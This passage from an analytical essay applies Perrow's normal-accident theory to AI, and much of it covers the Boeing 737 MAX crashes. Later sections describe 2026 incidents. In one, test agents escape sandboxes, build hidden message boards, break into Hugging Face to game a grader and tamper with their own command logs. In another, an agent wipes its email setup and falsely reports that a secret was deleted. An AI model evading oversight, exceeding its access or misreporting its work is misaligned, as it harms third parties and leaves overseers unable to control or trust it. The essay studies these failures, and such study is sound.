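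The advice on monitoring and backups is sensible even if the analyst misjudges complexity. The advice on central control is shakier because, according to Williams and Yampolskiy themselves, centralization reduces complexity but increases coupling.

The framework was tried on a Roomba robot vacuum, on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016. These examples show how hard it is to rate a system fairly. Tay was rated hard to observe partly because its engineers had not noticed the trouble, which is hindsight. HAL's rating for ability to escape its limits fell from 2 to 0 when it was scored as its crew would have seen it rather than with knowledge of the plot. The worst damage from the Roomba was put at a few hundred dollars, but a footnote adds that a similar robot had caught the hair of a woman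 asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her.

Williams and Yampolskiy admit that the line between linear and complex is "ultimately subjective", because a process that confuses a beginner may seem simple to someone with experience. They use energy to predict damage, which suits chemical plants better than software. HAL's control of life support rates as low energy, and therefore as low potential damage, although it could kill everyone aboard. Knight Capital's trading system also used little energy but caused enormous losses. Williams and Yampolskiy did not test whether systems with worse ratings have more accidents.

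### What a company could measure

Most of the framework's ratings are opinions, but a company that runs an AI system could replace some of them with measurements. Each of these six candidate measures would miss something important.

| Measure | What it indicates | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tools and permissions | Complexity | What each one allows: permission to run any command counts the same as permission to read a calendar |
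| Depth of the dependency graph, the longest chain of parts that rely on one another | Complexity | Links that nobody drew, such as two parts that run on the same model |
| Time people need to stop trouble, divided by the time trouble takes to do lasting harm | Coupling | Faults that nobody has seen yet, which may spread faster or take longer to diagnose |
| Share of actions that people can undo | Coupling | How much harm each action does: deleting the backups may be one action in a million |
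| Time needed to replace the model | Coupling | Whether the replacement makes the same mistakes |
| Correlation of errors between models | Both | Mistakes too rare to appear in a test |

Depth is the weakest of the six measures. Sammarco's example of a simple system is a line of dominoes, and a longer line is deeper but no harder to understand. His example of a complex system is a car windshield hit by a stone, where the cracks branch unpredictably. The number of independent paths through the diagram would capture this branching better, and it also best matched his volunteers' ratings.

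The closest measure of what Perrow called tight coupling is the time people take to stop a fault divided by the time the fault takes to do serious harm. When this ratio is above 1, people will usually be too late to prevent the harm. At Knight, the faulty account would have passed its $2 million limit in about one second, and the losses continued for about 45 minutes, so the ratio was around 2,700. But people take longer to stop a fault that confuses them, so the ratio partly measures complexity too. A company that timed its staff in a drill would get too low a ratio if the staff knew beforehand what was wrong.

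### Three deployments rated

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers, looks up orders, gives small refunds and passes difficult cases to staff. A software company has a coding agent that can run any command on its live systems without approval. Several firms have trading agents that buy and sell in the same market, some of which run on the same model. The values below are illustrative guesses, and the last row comes from Williams and Yampolskiy's lookup table.

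| | Customer service assistant | Coding agent | Trading agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | 4 | 1 | 3 each |
| Depth of the dependency graph | 3 | 8 | No limit, because the agents react to one another |
| Time to stop trouble ÷ time to lasting harm | 1 hour ÷ 1 day = 0.04 | 30 minutes ÷ 10 seconds = 180 | 10 minutes ÷ 1 minute = 10 |
| Share of actions people can undo | 95% | 99% | 50% |
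| Time needed to replace the model | Minutes, since staff can answer customers | A day | Minutes to switch off, but the firm still holds what it bought |
| Correlation of errors | Matters little with one model | High if the same model reviews the code | High among firms that share a model |
| Interactions | Linear | Complex | Complex |
| Coupling | Low | High | High |
| Risk of system accident | Low | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

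The two easiest measures to count, the number of tools and the share of actions that people can undo, are the most misleading. The coding agent has the fewest tools, because a single command line lets it do almost anything, and the highest share of actions that people can undo, so a company that tracked only those two numbers would conclude that it was the safest of the three. The label "Catastrophic" is also misleading, because the lookup table takes no account of how much harm the system could do. Tay received the same rating, though its worst damage was to Microsoft's reputation.

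Analysts can easily disagree about how tightly coupled the coding agent is. Suppose the company starts requiring an engineer to approve every change. An analyst who reads the policy might rate coupling low, which cuts the risk to medium, while one who watches the engineer approve forty changes in ten minutes might still rate coupling high. To agree on a rating, they would first have to agree on what counts as a real check.

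Analysts could also disagree about the trading agents' complexity. Regulators have known since 2010 what happens when many programs sell at once, so one analyst could reasonably call the interactions linear, which would lower the risk to medium. Another could reply that knowing the general pattern would not help anyone identify which agent had started the selling.

The assistant's low rating is the least doubtful, but even that depends on how customers behave. If the assistant mistakenly offered a 100 percent discount and someone shared it online, thousands of orders could arrive before staff noticed.

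### Data that could test the theory

These disputes would matter less if several people independently rated the same deployments before anything went wrong and published how often they agreed. With three categories, random guessers would agree about a third of the time. Raters who agreed 60 percent of the time would achieve only (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 40 percent, of the possible improvement over guessing. If agreement were that low, the definitions would need work before anyone used them to make predictions.

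Researchers would then need records of what happened to every deployment they had rated, including those that had no accidents. The AI Incident Database held 92 incidents when Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed it in 2021, but a list of incidents does not show how many similar systems ran without trouble. The records would have to include how many tasks each deployment had carried out, because a busy system has more chances to fail. They would also have to include its size and budget, so that researchers could check whether complexity and coupling helped predict accidents once size and budget were taken into account.

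A second group, who did not know the ratings, would sort the accidents into component failures and system accidents. Perrow's theory implies a specific pattern in the results:

rate of system accidents = a + b × complexity + c × coupling + d × (complexity × coupling)

If Perrow is right, d should be clearly positive and b and c should be small, because he expects system accidents where complexity and coupling are both high. Component failures need not follow this pattern. If system accidents were as common in loosely coupled deployments as in tightly coupled ones, the theory would be wrong about AI.

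Accident rates are easier to compare for AI than for nuclear power because so many organizations run similar deployments. Suppose system accidents happen five times per thousand deployments a year where complexity and coupling are both high, and once per thousand elsewhere. Following 2,000 deployments of each kind for a year would produce about ten accidents in the first group and two in the second, enough to suggest a difference. Getting the records would be harder, since few companies want to publish their failures and near misses.

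Researchers could adapt Sammarco's experiment to collect some evidence without waiting for accidents. They could give operators a simulated AI deployment, plant two faults at the same time, and ask them every few minutes what was wrong and what would happen next. The share of wrong answers would directly measure complexity, and the time operators took to stop the trouble would help measure coupling. But the researchers would have to choose which faults to combine, and Perrow's theory concerns combinations that nobody thought of.

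## System accidents and component failures: the Boeing 737 MAX

Testing Perrow's theory requires sorting accidents into system accidents and component failures, which is hard even when investigators agree on most of the facts. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. People have blamed the sensor, the aircraft's design, the pilots, Boeing and its regulator, and the official investigations contain enough detail to test each explanation.

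### MCAS and its assumptions

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner that American regulators first certified in 1967. Its engines had larger fans than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose lift. Part of Boeing's fix was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

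*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how MCAS worked. It operated when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold. The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabilizer. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

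MCAS became more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, where a small movement of the stabilizer has a large effect, and decided in 2016 to extend it to low speeds. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing also raised the system's limit to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. The original limit was about 0.6 degrees. The limit applied to each activation, so repeated activations could move the stabilizer much further.

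Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and kept that rating after the change. A higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis of how MCAS could fail. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognize the problem, correct it at once, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which ends with using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they matched guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It expected pilots to react within about four seconds.

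Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have moved it. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms a faulty sensor sets off. Boeing still had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator session and called the result catastrophic, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

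The crews also lacked information. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and decided against a cockpit light for it. An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error made it work only on planes with an optional display, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. The alert did not work on either plane that crashed.

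### Three flights

On October 28, 2018, engineers in Bali replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished one that read about 20 degrees too high. The first crew to face the fault survived. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a Florida repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated the sensor. The check that should have followed its installation either did not happen or did not catch the error.

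The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes that evening's flight to Jakarta. Just after takeoff the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the captain looked down for a checklist, an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit told him that the plane was diving. After three nose-down movements that nobody had commanded, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer's motor. When he turned it back on, the nose-down movements returned, so he switched it off for good. The column shook for about 96 minutes, until they landed.

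None of the three checklists he had worked through told him to land at the nearest airport. He reported the airspeed and altitude alerts but not the shaking, which he thought they had caused, and he did not mention the cutout switches. The next crew did not hear that using the switches was the one action that had worked, just as the operators at Three Mile Island had not heard what worked at Davis-Besse.

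That crew took off the next morning on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over six minutes. The pilots countered each push with their trim switches, but only partly for the last few. The plane hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

On March 10, 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines 302 lifted off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines to use the cutout switches, and the crew did so. But the plane was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The plane was also flying so fast that the hand wheel that moves the stabilizer was very hard to turn. About half a minute before impact, they apparently switched the stabilizer motor back on. They trimmed briefly, and five seconds later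 MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

### The sensor as the cause

Neither plane would have crashed without the false readings, and the FAA acted on that basis when it revoked Xtra's certificate on the day Indonesia published its report. The cause of the sensor failure on the Ethiopian plane is less clear, but neither proposed explanation involves a bad repair in Florida. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the failure to electrical faults, while the NTSB (2023) thought that something had hit the sensor, most likely a bird.

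Two sensors failed for different reasons and led to nearly identical crashes, which suggests that the sensor failures mattered less than how the aircraft responded to them. External sensors on airliners sometimes break, and on an earlier 737 the same fault would have shaken the control column and set off false alerts without moving the stabilizer.

Perrow's definition of a component failure accident still fits in one respect, because Boeing had anticipated that MCAS might activate by mistake, though it misjudged how the pilots would respond. Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) discusses a similar case, a faulty cargo-door latch involved in more than one DC-10 accident. Perrow treats these as normal accidents, but Downer classes them as component failures by Perrow's own criteria, because the failure of a single latch was enough to cause them.

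### Unforeseen interactions

The case for calling the Lion Air crash a system accident is strongest from the pilots' point of view. One sensor fed the stall warning, the airspeed and altitude calculations and MCAS, an example of what Perrow calls a common-mode connection. The pilots faced a stall warning, conflicting instruments and a heavy control column, and had to work out that these had a single cause involving a system nobody had told them about. They also had only five seconds after each correction before MCAS could activate again.

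Perrow's definition also requires several failures to interact. In the Lion Air crash, these included the bad repair, the missed check, the alert that did not work and the previous captain's incomplete report. But some of these failures were present in every 737 MAX without the optional display. Suppose an accident needs four independent conditions, each present on one flight in a thousand. All four will coincide on one flight in a trillion. If three are built into every plane, the accident will happen on one flight in a thousand.

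This explains why the crashes came only 132 days apart. Downer argues that a particular normal accident is very unlikely to happen twice, because it depends on a rare coincidence. By contrast, the House committee reported that the FAA estimated after the Lion Air crash that the design, if left uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The Lion Air crash can reasonably count as a system accident for its crew, though Boeing could have foreseen it. The Ethiopian crash is harder to describe that way, because by then Boeing, the FAA and the airlines all knew about the interaction.

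### Software that met its specification

A component interaction accident, in Leveson's sense, can happen without any part failing. MCAS seems to fit because its code did what Boeing had programmed it to do, pushing the nose down when the angle-of-attack reading was high and again when the reading stayed high. More reliable code would not have prevented either crash. Perrow's categories can easily miss this because they start from the failure of a part.

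The strict definition does not fit, however, because a sensor did fail on each plane. The MCAS code also met its detailed specification but violated Boeing's own broader design requirements. The House committee found that, under those requirements, MCAS should not interfere with the pilots' control of the plane in any objectionable way or hinder recovery from a dive.

Software that is safe in one aircraft can be dangerous in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS had already performed well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. AI developers are tempted to make the same argument when a model that has worked well as a chatbot is used in an agent with access to live systems.

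### Boeing, the FAA and Perrow's exclusions

The House committee put the most weight on organizational failures at Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists its five themes: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Boeing was losing ground to Airbus's new A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to switch their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required that training, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. "Conflicted representation" refers to the FAA's practice of delegating certification work to Boeing employees, who represented the regulator while working for the company.

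Perrow would almost certainly have excluded the crashes from his theory as avoidable, as he did with Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger. At Bhopal, several safety systems were out of service on the night of the leak. The operators at Chernobyl had disabled safety systems to run a test. Before Challenger, engineers had warned managers that cold weather could harm the seals on the booster rockets. In each case somebody knew about the danger and others went ahead anyway, and the 2012 simulator session makes Boeing's case similar.

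Organizational explanations also have a weakness. The committee found many bad decisions in about 600,000 pages of records, but a search that thorough would probably find them at many companies whose planes have not crashed. Perrow makes the same objection to investigators who never check the plants that had no accident. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots of its other models, apparently without similar crashes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and thought that Boeing's decisions alone would not have caused the crash.

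The opposite error is to blame the organizations that designed the plane and ignore how the crews flew it. The Ethiopian report named MCAS alone as the probable cause. According to Flightradar24, American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments on it. The NTSB (2022) objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

### Epistemic accidents

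Downer thinks Perrow's scheme leaves out an important kind of accident. Perrow treats component failures as avoidable in principle if engineers test and inspect carefully enough. Downer replies that no amount of testing can guarantee that engineers' beliefs are true, and calls an accident "epistemic" when it results from a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false.

His example is an accident involving another 737. On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines flight lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant was swept out and killed. Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels with straps meant to stop a tear from spreading, and had allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around the rivets, but laboratory experiments and decades of experience had convinced them that none could grow to 40 inches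 between inspections. But many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one long enough to defeat the straps. Investigators also criticized the airline's maintenance, so even this accident has an organizational explanation.

| | Normal accidents | Epistemic accidents | The 737 MAX crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone have foreseen them? | No | No | Largely, from the simulator session |
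| Where are they most likely? | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems | A new function on an old design |
| Will the same accident recur? | Very unlikely | Likely, until engineers correct the belief | Yes, within five months |
| Do they challenge engineers' knowledge? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, about pilots more than about aircraft |
| Do they teach engineers much? | Little | A great deal | A great deal |

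The MAX crashes match most of the epistemic column, but they fail its most important condition, that the mistaken belief was well justified. Boeing's belief about pilots was standard in the industry, but Boeing had evidence against it for this system and had tested it only under easier conditions. Aloha's engineers had done much more to justify their mistaken belief.

The concept of an epistemic accident fits the failures of trained networks better than Perrow's categories do. Developers reasonably expected that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task would change its behavior mainly on that task. The insecure-code experiments showed that the change could be much broader. The effect recurred with other kinds of data, and researchers learned a lot from it. It did not require several small failures to coincide. A flaw of this kind is also present in every copy of the model, as the MCAS design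 was in every 737 MAX.

Downer's concept of an epistemic accident fits AI failures imperfectly. His engineers had good reasons for beliefs that turned out to be false, whereas a company often releases a model knowing that its tests cover only a fraction of what users will do with it. If the model then behaves in a way nobody tested, the company took a known risk, and calling the result an epistemic accident would be too generous.

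AI companies also have less time than aircraft manufacturers to learn from mistakes. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that undetectable errors can survive even the most rigorous assessments, and he attributes aviation's safety record largely to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and studying each crash. Leading AI companies replace their models every few months, so what they learn from one model may not hold for the next.

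### What the classification changes

Each classification suggests a different remedy, both for the aircraft and for an AI deployment with a similar problem.

| Classification | Remedy for the 737 MAX | Equivalent for an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | Better sensors and stricter repair shops | Retrain or replace the model |
| System accident | Fewer functions that depend on one sensor, and more time for pilots to react | Separate the parts, and add a delay before actions that nobody can undo |
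| Component interaction accident | New requirements for MCAS | Change what the agent may do, and test the whole deployment |
| Organizational failure | Certifiers who do not work for the manufacturer | Outside evaluators who can delay a release |
| Epistemic accident | Evidence from real cockpits about how pilots react | Release slowly, and share what goes wrong |

In practice, people applied several of these remedies at once. Boeing announced that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once for a false reading, and would never move the stabilizer further than pilots could counter with the control column. These changes kept the same sensors but altered how the system used them, which is closer to Perrow's remedy for a system accident than to installing a better part. Congress tightened the FAA's oversight of delegated certification in 2020. Boeing also claimed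 that its changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air crash from ever happening again. That is plausible for this fault, but if the crash was a system accident, fixing this fault gives little assurance against other combinations of failures.

Under the new sensor rule, MCAS does not work when the sensors disagree. Airlines can accept this because a 737 MAX can finish its flight without MCAS. A company could likewise make an AI agent stop whenever an independent check disagreed with it, as long as the work could wait and the check did not run on the same model.

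## Whether the AI agent incidents of 2026 were system accidents

AI agents choose their own steps, unlike the software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, which followed fixed rules. In July 2026, several hundred agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. By Perrow's definition, this was a system accident if several failures interacted in a way that nobody anticipated and the people in charge could not understand what was happening during the critical period.

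### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a software flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests, to measure the most its models could do.

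OpenAI also invited outside researchers to study how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

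The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. But OpenAI's report shows that the trouble had begun two months earlier.

| 2026 | What agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
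|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for one another on the shared service during training | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet | Around this time, a team saw agents passing messages and getting forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the shared service | Traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes that agents had used |
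| July 7–9 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Restarted the evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 17 | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Traced a new alert, stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore did not connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents until July 20, a week after the attack ended. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

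### Perrow's test applied

Many things had gone wrong. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and at least some of those were impossible. Training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways their developers did not intend. Agents shared a single set of credentials for the internal service, which had flaws its maker did not know about. Hugging Face users had left their credentials in public, and Hugging Face's software also had flaws.

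Most of these failures would have done little harm alone. An agent with an impossible task would normally fail it, but these agents kept looking for another way, and the shared service let them find one another. Impossible or very hard tasks made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of finding one another, agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task, and METR believes that they could have scored full marks by submitting it. But agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up that check. The agents still spent days trying to fool it, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the check worked.

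OpenAI's report emphasizes agents looking for solutions to copy more. When METR had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the model classed about 60 as mainly interested in the grader and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' work. METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully, so the proportions are rough.

The July 6 repair also had a flaw that was hard to see. OpenAI wiped the message board and blocked the known routes to the internet. This fixed the service, but the research model had gone through training while agents were using the board, and the habit of using one was in its weights. Two days after the repair, its agents built a new board by a different method.

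It is harder to say that nobody anticipated the interaction. By July 6 people at OpenAI had seen agents pass messages, reach the internet and take over an internal service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board. As with the memo at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, the warning existed inside the company but had not reached the people who could act on it. Nobody seems to have expected the scale, though, with hundreds of agents dividing up the work, recruiting one another and appointing coordinators.

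People responded far too slowly to prevent serious harm. The agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's machines, but OpenAI started to contain them more than eight days after they first ran commands there, about 15 times as long. Hugging Face did better, locking the agents out within about two days. By then most of them had already stopped, because a large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR does not know.

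Before the attack, though, there was plenty of slack. Forty-six days passed between the first time agents reached the internet and the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers. Staff could have stopped the evaluation on June 27 with almost no downside, because a benchmark doesn't keep producing heat after it is paused, as a reactor does after shutdown. Trying to understand what the agents were doing before stopping them was a mistake. Knight Capital's staff made the same one when they tried to diagnose a faulty trading system before disconnecting it.

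The events were hard to follow even afterwards. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to study the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received. Most of the transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them. The scope METR agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response, and OpenAI could redact confidential details.

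There is a good case that the break-in was a system accident under Perrow's 1984 definition, though there is some doubt about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it. It was not a normal accident under his later, stricter definition, because OpenAI had a clear warning and let the evaluation continue.

### Normal accident or preventable error

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an essay by a historian of hacking, compares the break-in with the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread much too fast, and within hours it infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The damage led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team, which helped organizations deal with later attacks. The essay argues that people should expect incidents like the one at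 Hugging Face and even welcome them, because institutions learn from them.

This uses "normal accident" more loosely than Perrow did. A single bug explains most of what the worm did, so the incident looks more like a component failure. Perrow also did not welcome normal accidents, and he wanted society to give up some of the technologies that produce them. The idea that an early, fairly harmless failure can teach a profession what it had misunderstood is closer to Downer's account of epistemic accidents.

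Others read the same events as a series of avoidable errors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, stresses gaps in monitoring and governance.

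OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to Perrow's language. But it also says that the monitoring it now uses, in which software reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI could have prevented the accident with a kind of monitoring it was already using for some of its internal coding work.

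The claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its reviews after it knew what to look for, and it has not shown that the monitor would have picked out these agents from that week's other activity without also raising hundreds of false alarms. People also have to act on an alert. Staff correctly linked the June 27 alert to ExploitGym, but the break-in still happened two weeks later.

It is also doubtful that such incidents are rare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in July that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Perrow's normal accidents depend on unusual coincidences. If agents keep getting out of their test environments, it makes more sense to look for a common cause.

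### Other incidents that year

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on their tasks, according to The Decoder, which cites METR. If a single wrong setting let the agents out, these were component failures, because an engineer could have predicted the result from that setting alone. If the agents had to combine several weaknesses, as OpenAI's did, the incidents come closer to system accidents.

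The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report in August on unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet during its cybersecurity tests. METR cites the report as a sign that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. This makes it less likely that one oddly trained model at OpenAI explains the whole affair.

The agents at OpenAI and the UK institute were taking hacking tests. The best evidence on agents doing ordinary office work comes from an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Six agents had their own email accounts, chat access, file storage and the ability to run commands. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using them and trying to break them. The paper describes eleven cases in which something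 went wrong, counts at least ten significant security breaches, and describes several attacks that the agents resisted. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen, so the count doesn't show how often they would happen in normal use.

Most of the failures have a single mechanism. One agent refused to give a stranger its owner's Social Security number but, when asked, forwarded the whole email containing it. Others followed almost any harmless-looking instruction from people who did not own them.

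One case comes closer to a system accident. A researcher asked somebody else's agent, Ash, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its whole email setup after the researcher had agreed to this more than once. The reset cut off the owner's access to email through the agent. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A missing tool, unlimited permissions, no check on who could give orders and a false report combined to produce a result that neither the owner nor the researcher wanted. But the owner could fix this by reinstalling the email software, so in Perrow's terms it was only an incident.

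In another case, two agents received a suspicious email and correctly agreed that it was a fraud. But both had checked by trusting the same chat account, which the sender claimed to have taken over. Had the claim been true, the second agent would have added no protection. Shapira and colleagues also argue that one weakness may be permanent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell its owner's orders from orders planted in a document.

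### Parts that pursue goals

Perrow's theory has difficulty with these incidents because when OpenAI closed one route, its agents looked for another and found it. A failed part, such as the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island, does not do this. The agents were also more likely to join the message board when their task was harder and when OpenAI let them work on it for longer.

Agents that try combinations of faults can find a dangerous one much sooner than it would occur by chance. If only one of the 499,500 possible pairs of faults among a thousand valves is dangerous, those two faults may not occur together by chance for years. Seven hundred agents that each tried a different pair every minute would get through all the pairs in under twelve hours, and they would share what they found.

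Agents can also interfere with the instruments, whereas the misleading light at Three Mile Island was badly designed. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, agents had altered the record of some of their own commands, usually to test whether they could. These tests were small in scale, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic grader and rarely reasoned about deceiving people. But investigators who rely on the record have to worry about tampering in a way that Perrow's investigators did not.

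The agents' reasoning shows that many recognized they were outside the limits of their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to join the attack. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Still, the agents were not saboteurs. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents held back from steps they judged harmful, such as deleting Hugging Face's servers or emailing a researcher under false pretenses.

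Perrow could reply that the systems he studied always included people, who have goals. The captain of the *Torrey Canyon* was trying to catch a tide, and the crew at Three Mile Island was trying to keep the pressurizer from filling completely with water. Both made the accident worse by pursuing a sensible aim while misunderstanding the situation. The OpenAI agents, trying to satisfy a grader that was not there, fit that description surprisingly well.

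The reply is only partly right. Perrow's operators usually tried to contain the trouble once they knew about it, whereas these agents were the source of the trouble and were trying to get past the controls meant to contain them. When people do that, we call it a break-in, and security engineers plan for it by assuming that someone will find any gap. Nobody wanted to harm Hugging Face, so the event was an accident from OpenAI's point of view, but for Hugging Face it was an attack.

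An agent that searches for ways around obstacles both strengthens and weakens the argument that AI is a normal accident technology. The argument's second premise is that failures will eventually interact in ways designers did not foresee, and a searching agent makes this happen much sooner. But such an agent also makes the accident easier to foresee in general terms. A designer cannot list every route out of a sandbox, but can expect that thousands of persistent agents with impossible tasks will look for one. The makers of such a system therefore have less excuse for being surprised by an accident than the designers of a cooling loop did.

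Goal-seeking parts can also be made safer with better instructions, a remedy that Perrow did not have for parts such as valves. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its public products could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

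## What it means to call accidents inevitable

Perrow's argument concludes that a complex and tightly coupled system will have a system accident if people run it for long enough, and Maas wants regulators to treat AI accidents as inevitable. "Inevitable" could mean at least three things here:

- Every such system will have an accident sooner or later.
- If there are many such systems and they run for a long time, at least one of them will almost certainly have an accident.
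- No design can remove the possibility of an accident.

Perrow's writings contain support for all three. His comparison with death suggests that every system will have its accident, since everyone dies. Perrow (2011) writes in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that normal accidents "will inevitably occur" in the complex, tightly coupled systems of modern society, which is a claim about those systems as a group. He adds that some systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort". He is more careful in *Normal Accidents*, where he calls only the unexpected interactions of failures inevitable and describes system accidents as "uncommon, even rare".

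### One chance in a thousand

Suppose a system has a 0.001 chance of a serious accident each year. If 100 such systems run independently for ten years, the chance of at least one accident is:

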